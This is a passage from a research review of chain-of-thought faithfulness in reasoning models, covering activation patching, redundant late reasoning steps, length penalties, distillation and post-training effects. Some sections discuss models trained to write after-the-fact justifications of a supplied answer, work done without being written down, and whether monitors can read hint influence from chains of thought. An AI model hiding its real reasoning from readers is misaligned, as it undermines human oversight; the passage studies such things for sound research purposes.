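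Their problems make the implied answer easy to work out. Each prompt lists facts about made-up names, and the model must follow a chain of two to six of them. An invented example would be:

- The guard of Mip is Tol.
- The guard of Tol is Fen.
- The guard of Ruk is Zan.

When asked for the guard of the guard of Mip, the model should write "Tol" as step 1 and "Fen" as step 2. If the experimenters change step 1 to "Ruk", a model that uses the written step should answer "Zan". The model can't have learned any of these names in training, so it has to take the facts from the prompt.

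#### Editing the text and replacing activations

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed the same steps in two ways. In the behavioural test, they replaced the name in the text, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In the causal test, as they call it, they left the text unchanged and used activation patching. The chain still read "Tol", but at that word they replaced the activations in one layer with those from a run in which the model had written "Ruk".

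| Share of changes that led to the predicted answer | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-1.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text | 88.2 | 67.6 |
| Replaced activations | 76.9 | 54.8 |

For Qwen3-4B, putting the same activations at a random place in the chain produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time. Making the replacement after the model had answered never produced it. So most of the effect depends on changing the step itself before the model has used it.

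On matched cases in the larger model, the edited text produced the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than the replaced activations did. The gap was 20.2 points on two-step problems and 6.6 points on six-step problems. In the smaller model, the overall gap was 9.9 points. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how often a model's answer depends on its written steps, especially on easy problems, and that researchers should treat such results as upper limits.

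The gap may instead show that patching is a weaker intervention. Replacing the activations for the fact in the prompt, which the model needs to solve the problem, changed the answer as predicted only 83% of the time. That is below the 88.2% for edited text, so patching seems to miss some real effects. A plausible reason is that the replacement was made at layer 8 of 36, so the earlier layers still carried the original name and later words could draw on it. Editing the text removes the original name from the step completely. Both tests are also causal in the ordinary sense, since each changes something and measures the result.

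#### Why the rate is so much higher than on GSM8K

Editing a name in Qwen3's steps on the lookup problems changed the answer as predicted 88% of the time, while changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer on GSM8K less than 9% of the time. Both models could have found the mistake by rereading the prompt. The required format may explain much of the difference, because Qwen3 had to write each step as a label and a name, which left little room for a remark such as "wait, that should be Tol". The lookup problems also offer no shortcut, because each name determines which fact the model needs next.

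In the larger model, the rate for replaced activations stayed between 75% and 79% as problems went from two steps to six. In the smaller model, it fell from 68% to 30%, so its written steps seem to have had less influence on longer problems. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports the opposite trend with difficulty. One possible reason for the fall is that a weaker model loses track of a long chain, so a changed step is less likely to lead to the one answer counted in the rate.

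## Long endings and rewards that ignore length

Many late steps in a reasoning model's chain seem to have no effect on the answer. One explanation is that training never penalized them. Developers often train reasoning models with an outcome-only reward, which is the same for a correct answer after 50 steps as after 5. Zhai and colleagues argue that this kind of reward leads to these long endings. They support this with a mathematical proof and with measurements showing that models write far more than they need on easy problems. The proof fails for a model that can tell when it has solved the problem, and other experiments suggest that models also copy long endings from their training text.

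### How much of a correct chain the model can do without

Zhai and colleagues gave four reasoning models 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, and sampled three chains per problem. They kept the 1,880 of 2,520 chains that ended in a correct answer and measured the redundancy of each, defined as 1 minus the fraction of its steps in the shortest sufficient prefix. To force an answer from a prefix, they opened an answer box and allowed the model 64 tokens, which left it little room to go on reasoning. They also asked an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, for the answer given each prefix.

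| Model | Problems | Steps per chain | Median sufficient prefix (steps) | Redundancy, own answers (%) | Redundancy, outside model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0 | 58.2 |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5 | 59.7 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0 | 60.2 |
| R1-distilled 7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5 | 34.1 |
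| R1-distilled 7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9 | 31.0 |

Redundancy ranges from 61% to 93% and falls as problems get harder. Between the easiest and hardest of the five MATH-500 levels, it drops from 72% to 59% in DeepSeek-R1 and from 73% to 46% in the distilled model. The number of steps needed grows much faster, from 1.6 to 19 in DeepSeek-R1 and from 1 to 30.5 in Qwen3. On hard problems, the models need a lot of their reasoning, but a large share of the chain still comes after the steps they need.

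The outside model needs longer prefixes, and for Qwen3 the gap is almost 60 points. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from its own style of text. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 can solve the rest of the problem when forced to answer, and GPT-4o-mini can't. If so, Qwen3 is working out an answer that the short prefix doesn't contain.

Zhai and colleagues also deleted steps one at a time, which changed the answer for only 0.9% of the steps they tested on MATH-500 and 4.1% on GSM8K. But chains repeat themselves, which hides the importance of single steps. In another of their tests, the last 5% of QwQ's chains was enough to recover the answer every time.

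### Could the model have answered from the question?

Zhai and colleagues began their search for a sufficient prefix at step 1, so they never asked the models to answer with no reasoning at all, which is the question-only control that Garcia recommends. In one of their examples, the problem states that the domain of log x² is x < a or x > b and asks for a + b. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps, and the first was enough, giving a redundancy of 98.8%. But the model may have been able to answer 0 from the question alone.

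When one step is enough, the formula reduces to 1 − 1/N for a chain of N steps. A 5-step chain scores 80% and a 50-step chain 98%, whatever the steps contain. One step is enough for at least half the chains in six of the table's eight rows, so the scores largely reflect how many steps each model writes. The distilled model's low score on GSM8K, for example, comes mainly from its short chains.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did include the empty prefix, mostly for questions about images. Many questions needed no written reasoning. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the model VL-Rethinker got 82.4% right without a chain and 83.6% with one. Reasoning helped more on harder mathematics, raising the model MM-Eureka's score on MathVerse from 39% to 48%.

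The first correct forced answer may also be a lucky guess, since Zhai and colleagues didn't check that it stayed correct. Caldarella and colleagues found that stopping VL-Rethinker at its first correct answer would have raised its AI2D score to 90.7%, and they count the 7.1-point difference as harm from further reasoning. But this rule counts a question as correct if any of the model's many attempts is right. Someone guessing among four options 15 times would be right at least once 99% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost more correct answers on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). Luck doesn't easily explain that difference, although the free-form questions may also have been harder.

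*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses a measure that is much less sensitive to a single lucky answer. It samples several answers at each cut, starting with no reasoning, and picks the earliest cut that reaches the highest accuracy.

Even so, other measures also show a long ending. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) studied the same distilled 7-billion-parameter model in *The Halt Vector*. Its confidence in the correct answer levelled off after a median of about 1,650 tokens, while the same chains ran to about 3,700. About 55% of the text came after this point, close to the 61% that Zhai and colleagues report for the model on MATH-500. However, Jayabahu and Adeleke warn that confidence in an answer's first token can be high before the model has done any reasoning, because the model may just be predicting the answer's format.

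### The theorem and its proof

Zhai and colleagues model reasoning as a series of choices. At each step, the model can try to make progress, write something idle or stop. A problem requires K successful attempts at progress, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. If T is the number of steps and λ is the cost of each one, training maximises:

J = P(at least K successes) − λ × E[T]

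An outcome-only reward has λ = 0. The theorem states that no policy with a finite expected number of steps is then optimal. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any policy with a finite expected number of steps. It makes some finite number of attempts, M.
2. All M attempts could fail, with probability (1 − p)^M. This is above zero, so the policy sometimes fails.
3. Now change the policy so that whenever it would stop with fewer than K successes, it keeps trying until it has K.
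4. The changed policy succeeds with probability 1, so it earns more than the original.

However, the changed policy also has a finite expected length, because it needs at most K/p extra attempts on average. Suppose K = 1 and p = 0.5. A policy that tries until it succeeds and then stops takes two attempts on average and is always right. No policy can earn more, so this one is optimal and the theorem is false as stated. The error is that step 2 assumes the original policy can't see which attempts succeeded, while step 3 lets the changed policy see this.

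The theorem does hold if no policy can observe its own progress. But another attempt then always improves the odds, so the only optimal policy never stops and therefore never gives an answer.

#### The same problem with and without a cost

Suppose again that K = 1 and p = 0.5, and that the model can't tell whether it has succeeded. The chance of success after n attempts is 1 − 0.5ⁿ.

| Attempts | Value with no cost | Value at 0.02 per step |
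|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.869 |
| 6 | 0.984 | 0.864 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.799 |

With no penalty for length, more attempts are always better. At a penalty of 0.02 per step, the model should stop after five attempts, because the fifth adds 0.031 and the sixth only 0.016. At 0.60, even the first attempt would lose value, so the model should make none. A model that can track its progress would need two attempts on average, for a value of 0.96 at the 0.02 penalty.

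Real models are somewhere in between, because their confidence partly tracks whether an answer is right. The less confident a model is, the more another check raises its expected outcome-only reward. Once the model is confident, idle steps don't change the reward. An outcome-only reward therefore explains why training might fail to remove a long ending, but not why the model began to write one.

### When more reasoning stops paying

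The theorem also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that a success can't be lost. In practice, accuracy levels off, for instance because a model keeps repeating the same mistake. If accuracy is 90% after 5 steps and still 90% after 50, an outcome-only reward doesn't favour the longer chain, and if accuracy falls with more steps, it favours stopping earlier.

Jayabahu and Adeleke report such a fall. Compared with stopping at the best moment, continuing turned a right answer into a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and corrected a wrong one on 5.1%. The loss is much larger than the 3.6 points that Zhou and colleagues measured in a smaller model, and it may include chains that hit the 16,000-token limit before answering. But if even part of the loss is real, these endings are not optimal under an outcome-only reward.

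#### Token limits

A chain that runs out of tokens before it answers usually earns no reward, so a token limit penalizes length even when the reward formula doesn't. Zhai and colleagues write that such limits keep real chains finite. But they are probably not the main restraint, because chains would then tend to fill the available space, and many stop far short of it. The shortest tenth of DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 chains average 141 words, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

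A length limit can shorten chains considerably when the training set includes moderately easy problems. In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 16,000-token limit and no length penalty. They kept the moderately easy problems, which developers often discard, and gave them slightly more weight. The model's solutions became nearly half as long, while its accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed the same.

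The mix of problems may matter because habits carry over from hard problems to easy ones. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) looked at problems that models already answered correctly, so longer reasoning could not improve accuracy. Reinforcement learning and training on reasoning text both made these answers longer. According to the paper, hard problems teach a model to use words that open a new line of reasoning, and the model then uses them everywhere. This explains the extra text on easy problems better than the theorem does, though a reward that ignores length does not correct the habit.

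#### Endings copied from a teacher

A distilled model learns to imitate another model's text, so it may receive no reward for correct answers. Zhai and colleagues argue that it inherits the teacher's long endings. They have some indirect evidence. When they ranked seven MATH-500 subjects by redundancy, the rankings for DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled student correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

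Kang and colleagues tested this directly, using correct chains by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that stated the right answer more than six times. They cut each chain after its first, second or later candidate answer, up to the sixth, and had the model that wrote it add a final reply. They then trained a Llama model and a Qwen2.5 model on the six resulting training sets of 28 million tokens each.

Models trained on chains with six candidate answers wrote about 5,600 more tokens after their first candidate than models trained on chains with one. The text before the first candidate stayed about the same length. A model can therefore write a long ending because the chains it was trained on had long endings.

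This result also shows a problem with giving a cut-off as a percentage. Suppose a model finds its answer after 3,000 tokens. If the ending grows from 1,000 tokens to 6,000, the answer moves from 75% of the way through the chain to 33%, even though the model still finds it after 3,000 tokens.

### Training on reflections improves the first answer

The long endings in Kang and colleagues' training sets improved models' first answers much more than their ability to correct mistakes. Models trained on six candidate answers per question scored 4.05 percentage points higher than those trained on one, even though the six-candidate set covered only about half as many questions (3,405 compared with 6,754). Of this gain, 3.75 points came from a more accurate first candidate and only 0.3 from the text after it. Kang and colleagues suggest that the later passages expose a model to several ways of solving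 the same problem, but they did not test this.

They tested whether examples of successful correction teach a model to correct itself. For each of 6,000 problems, they had one chain that fixed a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of correcting chains in the training data from 0% to 100%. The table shows how often the trained models followed a wrong candidate answer with a correct one.

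| Share of correcting chains | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 5.3 | 3.6 |

There is no clear trend. Reinforcement learning seems to have a similar effect to training on longer chains. In two pairs of models tested before and after reinforcement learning, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later text grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

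So a step can have little effect on the answer in its own chain and still be useful as training data. Removing endings from training text is riskier than stopping a trained model early, because it could make the model's first answers worse.

### Charging for text after the answer

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, tried to remove the endings by changing the reward. Their method finds the first sentence in the reasoning that states the model's final answer and counts the tokens after it. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns:

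reward = 1 − β × (tokens after the answer first appears)

With β = 0.0002, an ending of 1,000 tokens reduces the reward from 1 to 0.8. Text before the answer carries no penalty. Chang and colleagues call the ending "answer-stable". In one check on MATH-500, the first complete answer matched the final one in 96% of chains.

They trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table averages the results over five sets of math problems. The token counts are estimates calculated from each set's average length and average share.

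| | 1.5B, before | 1.5B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reasoning after the answer (%) | 40 | 14 | 38 | 18 |
| Tokens up to the answer | 2,030 | 1,740 | 2,000 | 1,430 |
| Tokens after the answer | 1,320 | 270 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Accuracy (%) | 44.7 | 52.0 | 55.2 | 61.6 |

The answer moved later as a share of the chain, from about 60% to 86% in the smaller model, mostly because the ending got shorter. The answer actually came slightly earlier when measured in tokens. If the models had avoided the penalty by holding back the answer until the end, the text before it would have grown.

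Chang and colleagues report relative accuracy gains of 16.3% and 11.5%, or 7.3 and 6.4 percentage points. Much of the improvement probably comes from more attempts finishing within the 8,192-token limit. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model ran out of tokens in 73% of attempts at AIME 2024, where accuracy rose by 10 points after training. On MATH-500, it ran out in 7% of attempts, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Shortening the endings did little harm to accuracy, but the gains don't show that the longer endings had been making answers worse.

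The experiment fits the explanation that models write long endings because nothing penalises them, but doesn't prove it, since a penalty can shorten endings whatever made them long. Chang and colleagues also don't report a run with the same limit and no penalty on the ending, so some of the shortening may come from the limit and from their training algorithm, which separately penalises overlong answers.

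#### Penalties on the whole chain

Penalizing the length of the whole chain also works. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, used the simplest penalty, a cut-off on the number of tokens, and shortened output by more than 70%. They argue that accuracy losses in earlier work came from poor reinforcement-learning methods, not from the penalty. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, 23% of the 1.5-billion-parameter DLER model's reasoning still came after the answer, but its average accuracy was higher than that of their own model (54.9% versus 52.0%). A penalty aimed at the ending therefore removes more of it but doesn't necessarily improve the answers.

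A badly chosen length penalty can make training fail. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) penalized every token, up to a total of 1, and gave a reward of either 2 or 5 for a correct answer. In both settings, the model learned to write almost nothing and accuracy fell to zero. With a reward of 2, and ignoring a separate reward for formatting, a full-length chain has a positive expected reward only if the model is right more than half the time. A fixed token budget, with no penalty for tokens within it, avoided the collapse.

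Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, protected important steps from the length penalty. To judge a step's importance, they trained the model to be less likely to write that step and measured how much the model's confidence in the answer changed. Their 7-billion-parameter model used 62% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. They did not measure where in the chain the answer settled.

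#### Does the model find the answer sooner?

Jayabahu and Adeleke tried length penalties and separate token budgets for each problem. Both methods shortened the longest chains, but neither changed the earliest point at which a forced answer was correct. Chang and colleagues saw a slight shift in their models, which is compatible with this result because they recorded when the answer appeared in the text. A model can learn to write down an answer sooner without being able to produce it any sooner.

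Jayabahu and Adeleke then tried to teach the model to stop at that point. They found a direction in its activations that separates text written before its confidence settles from text written after. Using 24 problems, they trained the model to shift its activations in this direction once its forced answer was correct. On five new sets of problems, the model wrote about 24% less reasoning with roughly the same accuracy. Training with a random direction did not shorten the chains.

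### Training on partial chains

Training can also make a model better at answering from less reasoning. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, made two copies of a model and kept one fixed. The fixed copy wrote a full chain and an answer. The other copy read an opening portion of that chain, of random length, and learned to give the same answer. The training did not use the dataset's correct answers or reward brevity.

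They then let the trained model write its own chains and forced an answer at different token limits. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on new problems of the same kind as those used in training:

| Reasoning tokens allowed | GSM8K, before (%) | GSM8K, after (%) | MATH-500, before (%) | MATH-500, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.3 | 63.5 | 21.2 | 25.8 |
| 256 | 54.7 | 86.3 | 26.0 | 35.2 |
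| 512 | 83.2 | 92.1 | 45.4 | 58.0 |
| 8,192 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |

The cut-off did move in this case. On GSM8K, the trained model was more accurate after 256 tokens than the original was after 512. The average length of its correct chains also fell, from 783 tokens to 247 on GSM8K and from 2,810 to 1,570 on MATH-500. This method shortened the chains without any reward, although Zhai and colleagues write that any fix must make the reward depend on length.

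The results were worse on some other problems. With the full 8,192 tokens, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 81.3% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and from 34.2% to 24.2% on a harder mathematics set called Dolci. Silvestri and Cetin also chose the best of four saved versions of each model by its score on the evaluation problems, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are.

The trained model may write more efficiently, do more of the work without writing it down, or both. There is some evidence of unwritten work on Countdown, where accuracy rose from 11.7% to 27.2% with only 32 tokens of reasoning, barely enough to begin a calculation. Moving the cut-off earlier in this way could make a model cheaper to run but also make its answers rely less on reasoning that people can read.

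## One model measured after each stage of training

To find out whether training changes how much a model relies on its reasoning, researchers can test the same model before and after each stage. The Qwen2.5 and R1-distilled pairs discussed earlier didn't allow this comparison. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton (2026) tests three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage:

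- **Fine-tuned version.** The model has learned to imitate example answers.
- **Preference-trained version.** It has also learned to favour the better of two answers.
- **Final version.** It has also had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Dalton finds that blocking access to parts of the reasoning affects the two later versions of the model more strongly. Most of that increase comes with preference training, before reinforcement learning starts.

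### Why carries make a good test

The problems are sums of two numbers with two, four or six digits each. In every column, a person adds the two digits and any carry from the previous column, writes the last digit of the total and carries the rest. For 478 + 256:

| Column | Total | Digit written | Carry to next column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8 + 6 = 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 | 3 | 1 |
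| Hundreds | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 7 | 0 |

The answer is 734. If the carry into the hundreds column were 0, the answer would be 634. Dalton therefore knows what information each column requires and what answer a changed carry should produce. Word problems rarely allow such exact predictions.

The model is also unlikely to have memorised the longer sums. Dalton searched about 2.6 million training records from the three stages for 98 different sums of each length and found 76 of the two-digit sums, one of the four-digit sums (9999 + 1) and none of the six-digit sums. The search didn't cover the earlier pretraining data.

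One weakness is that Dalton leaves out runs in which the final version never stops reasoning. On 290 problems that the fine-tuned and final versions both completed with and without a chain of thought, writing one raised accuracy by 2.4 points in the fine-tuned version and 6.2 points in the final version. The 3.8-point difference between these gains could be chance (95% interval −2.1 to 9.7 points).

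### Reading carries and swapping chains

Dalton trained probes to read the carries from the activations of the fine-tuned and final versions. These are the results for the carry coming into a column:

| Where the probe reads | Fine-tuned (%) | Final (%) | Guessing the commoner value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 71.1 | 73.8 | 57.3 |
| Two-thirds through the chain | 57.2 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
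| Answer digits | 66.9 | 63.0 | 57.0 |

Later training made little difference to how well the probes could read carries. But two-thirds of the way through the chain, the probes did hardly better than guessing, so the comparison there is not very informative. Each probe also had at most 192 training problems, while each activation has 4,096 numbers, so probes with more data might do better.

Dalton could not reliably control the carry by editing the activations. In 64 pairs of problems, replacing the activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer. The model may not use the information the probes find, or it may store the carry across more layers and tokens than the edits covered.

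The written chains differed more. Dalton gave every version chains written by each of the three, on 77 problems. All three answered more accurately with chains from the final version, and all did about equally well with any given set of chains. Later training therefore seems to have improved what the model writes more than how it uses a chain. A separate test on 100 shorter problems gives figures for two of the versions:

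| Version answering | Chain from fine-tuned version (% correct) | Chain from final version (% correct) | No chain (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 89 | 96 | 99 |
| Final | 91 | 95 | 98 |

The fine-tuned version's chains led to the right answer on 90 of these problems and the final version's on 97. The accuracies in the table are very close to those figures, so the models may just be taking the answer from the chain. They didn't need a chain for these problems, but a wrong one still misled them. The fine-tuned version's chain was wrong on ten problems that both versions could solve unaided. Given that chain, the fine-tuned version repeated the wrong answer on all ten and the final version on seven.

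Partial chains did even more harm, with accuracy of only 17–22% when Dalton cut them two-thirds of the way through. On longer sums too, accuracy tended to start high, drop once the chain began and recover near the end. Dalton suggests that an unfinished calculation can push the model towards writing an intermediate figure. A wrong forced answer after a cut is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the missing steps, since it may have answered correctly with no steps at all.

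### Hiding one statement, then two

Language models use attention to take in information from earlier tokens. Dalton blocks later tokens from attending to one statement in the chain, which hides it from the rest of the calculation without changing the text. As in *Thought Anchors*, the importance score is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's predictions change. The score here is the largest change for any later statement or for the answer.

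Statements that add a carry or pick out the digits to be added scored higher after preference training and in the final version than in the fine-tuned version. Formatting and repetitions of the question scored low in all three. Hiding a statement had an average effect on the next one of 0.75 in the fine-tuned version, 1.32 after preference training and 1.42 in the final version.

A stronger reaction doesn't necessarily mean better use of the reasoning. The preference-trained version was slightly less accurate with a chain (81%) than without one (83%), though this difference could be due to chance. A model with more confident predictions can also show a larger divergence after the same disturbance. On subtraction, the scores for statements about borrowing differed less between versions.

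Dalton then let the models continue writing with a statement hidden. Hiding one that used a carry changed the digit in its column about as often as hiding a random statement. But the model could often get the carry from the statement before:

- Tens: 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1.
- Hundreds: 4 + 2 + 1 (carry) = 7.

So Dalton hid both the statement that produced the carry and the one that used it. The table shows how often the whole answer was right.

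| Version | Nothing hidden (%) | Random pair hidden (%) | Carry pair hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 92.9 | 89.3 | 57.1 |
| Preference-trained | 78.6 | 71.4 | 60.7 |
| Final | 92.9 | 78.6 | 53.6 |

Hiding the carry pair lowered accuracy much more than hiding a random pair, especially in the fine-tuned version, where the extra loss was 32 points, and the final version, where it was 25. There is therefore no sign that later training created this dependence. Hiding the carry pair also changed digits in other columns and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry was probably not the only cause of the loss. Dalton reports using 51 problems, but all nine percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 28 and none do out of 51, so the sample may be smaller than reported.

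#### When a result appears twice

Single-step tests have the same problem with any chain that repeats itself. For example, a chain for the egg problem might contain "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" and later "so 9 eggs are left to sell". If the model answers correctly 95% of the time when it can read at least one of these statements and 40% of the time when it can read neither, removing only one has no effect, even though removing both lowers accuracy by 55 points.

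Zhai and colleagues conclude from their own deletion tests that more than 90% of steps are individually dispensable. That doesn't mean the model could do without all those steps at once, or that it ignored them when they were there.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tries to estimate the amount of backup from single-step tests. It argues that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, removing a step can disrupt at most 1/k of them. It infers about three routes for a model in which 37% of steps were necessary. But if each of the three routes is enough by itself, removing a step from one leaves two that still work, so the answer need not change. The 37% may instead be the share of steps with no backup.

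Testing combinations of steps is more informative, but a 20-step chain has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Dalton could choose a promising pair because the rules of addition show where the chain produces and uses each carry.

### Random reasoning and planted hints

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, use a wider range of tasks to test how training affects a model's reliance on its reasoning. They replace the model's reasoning with random reasoning and, separately, add a wrong hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by an incorrect answer. They measure the effect of each change as the fall in accuracy divided by the largest possible fall. For example, random reasoning lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on multiplication from 99% to 65.2%, an effect of 34.1%.

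They call the result ideal if random reasoning has a statistically significant effect and the hint does not. Each model in the table did six arithmetic, mathematics and logic tasks.

| Model | Main training | Tasks with an ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Human preferences | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction examples | 3 |
| R1-distilled 32B | Distillation | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 5 |
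| DeepSeek-R1 | Mixed, including reinforcement learning | 5 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens the causal link from reasoning to answer and that distillation does not. Their own before-and-after tests support the first claim only in part. They trained two 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning for 2,000 steps. These are the average effects over the six tasks:

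| Starting model | Effect of random reasoning (%) | Effect of the hint (%) | Tasks with an ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 41 → 65 | 56 → 15 | 0 → 2 |
| Instruction-trained | 61 → 59 | 7.5 → 5.5 | 1 → 4 |

With training, the base model's answers came to depend more on the reasoning. Much of the increase came from addition, where the effect of random reasoning rose from 5% to 98%. Base models often don't follow instructions well, so part of the increase may have come from the model learning to use a supplied chain at all.

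The average effect of the reasoning fell slightly in the instruction-trained model, but more of its results were ideal because hints misled it less. On LogiQA, the effect of the hint fell only from 3.1% to 1.9%, which was enough to make it statistically insignificant, so the task now counted as ideal.

Fu and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at three stages of training. The average effect of random reasoning was 40% in the base model, 32% after fine-tuning and 30% after preference training. But Dalton found that sensitivity to written steps rose with preference training. The studies use different models and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but preference training doesn't seem to have a consistent effect.

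### Models trained to justify a supplied answer

A test that can detect reasoning written after the fact should flag a model trained to reason that way. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) built such a model from Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model from the same family as Dalton's. They chose three tasks that another model could do well only with a chain of thought, such as finding the largest connected area in a grid. They trained one copy of Olmo on 5,000 correct chains per task. They trained a second copy on the same chains, but with prompts that gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it.

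They measured how much each model needed its chain by comparing the probability of its answer with the chain (p) and without it (q):

necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

Necessity is 0.91 if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 without the chain, and zero if it stays at 0.9. As training went on, necessity fell in the model that received the answers relative to the other model, so the test detected the model with the answers on all three tasks.

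This case was easy to detect. When Liu and colleagues removed the chain, they left the correct answer in that model's prompt, so it could copy the answer, while the other model had none to copy. The result shows that the test works when the prompt contains the answer, but a model that had settled on an answer internally would be harder to detect. Removing the answer from the prompt would show whether the training itself had made the model less dependent on its chain.

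The formula can also give a high score to a chain that hardly affects the answer. If the answer's probability is 0.9999 with the chain and 0.99 without it, necessity is 0.98, even though the model would almost always give the same answer without the chain.

Training a model on reasoning written with the answer already known can lower its accuracy, even if every chain ends correctly. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of producing training chains that differ only in whether the model writing them sees the correct answer. Showing it the answer lowered the trained model's MATH-500 score by 16.2 points. Most of the loss came from chains that stated the answer early instead of working it out, and telling the writing model to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of it. This is good evidence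 that models can learn a bad reasoning habit from their training text, though the paper measures accuracy, not reliance on the reasoning steps.

Ordinary distillation doesn't always train a model to choose its answer first and then justify it. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) looked for this habit in a distilled medical model by forcing an answer before the chain of thought and after each step. The results went in the opposite direction from what the habit would produce.

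### How much is due to training?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of training as a cause, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 puzzle tasks with an outcome-only reward, which causes long endings according to the theorem in the previous section. They cut each chain at every token and measured the difference between the answer's probability at that point and its probability after the full chain. The average difference is near zero if the answer was already settled at the start, which would put the reasoning horizon very early.

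This average fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. But on the tasks where the final chains mattered least and were hardest for another model to follow, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. The model probably stopped relying on its chains there because it didn't need them.

On eight tasks where reliance had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on a few reasoning examples from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers, and then gave it the same outcome-only reward. With 64 examples, measured reliance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, so the same reward can lead to very different results depending on what the model has already learned. Adding a reward for reliance also raised it, with similar accuracy.

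The choice of training problems also matters. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) used reinforcement learning on several kinds of problem and tested whether a second model could detect from the chain of thought when a hint had affected the answer. Training often made this easier, especially on instruction-following problems, but training Qwen3-4B on science questions made it slightly harder on science. They attribute the gains mainly to more predictable output and more attention to the prompt, not to stronger reliance on the reasoning.

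Comparisons between finished models give less consistent results. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured how often models changed their first answer after a chain of thought. Distilled models did so 65% of the time, instruction-trained models 25% and models trained with reinforcement learning 24%. Fu and colleagues tested the same three 32-billion-parameter models and found that the one trained with reinforcement learning came closest to the ideal.

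Lewis-Lim and colleagues test whether a model's own reasoning changes its first guess, while Fu and colleagues test whether random reasoning can mislead it. The distilled models were also less certain at the start, so their chains could change the answer more easily. Lewis-Lim and colleagues took most of their questions from sets where earlier work had found that a chain helps little.

Later training may make little difference on a task where the chain is essential. Xin compared base and fully trained Qwen3 models on a puzzle about letters that swap boxes. Among problems where the model had tracked the letters correctly, the base and trained models followed a falsified step at rates within 3 percentage points of each other from 4 billion parameters upward. But these models already followed the false step at least 91% of the time, so there was little room for an increase. At 1.7 billion parameters,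 the rate was 58% in the base model and 86% in the trained one, which was also much better at tracking the letters.

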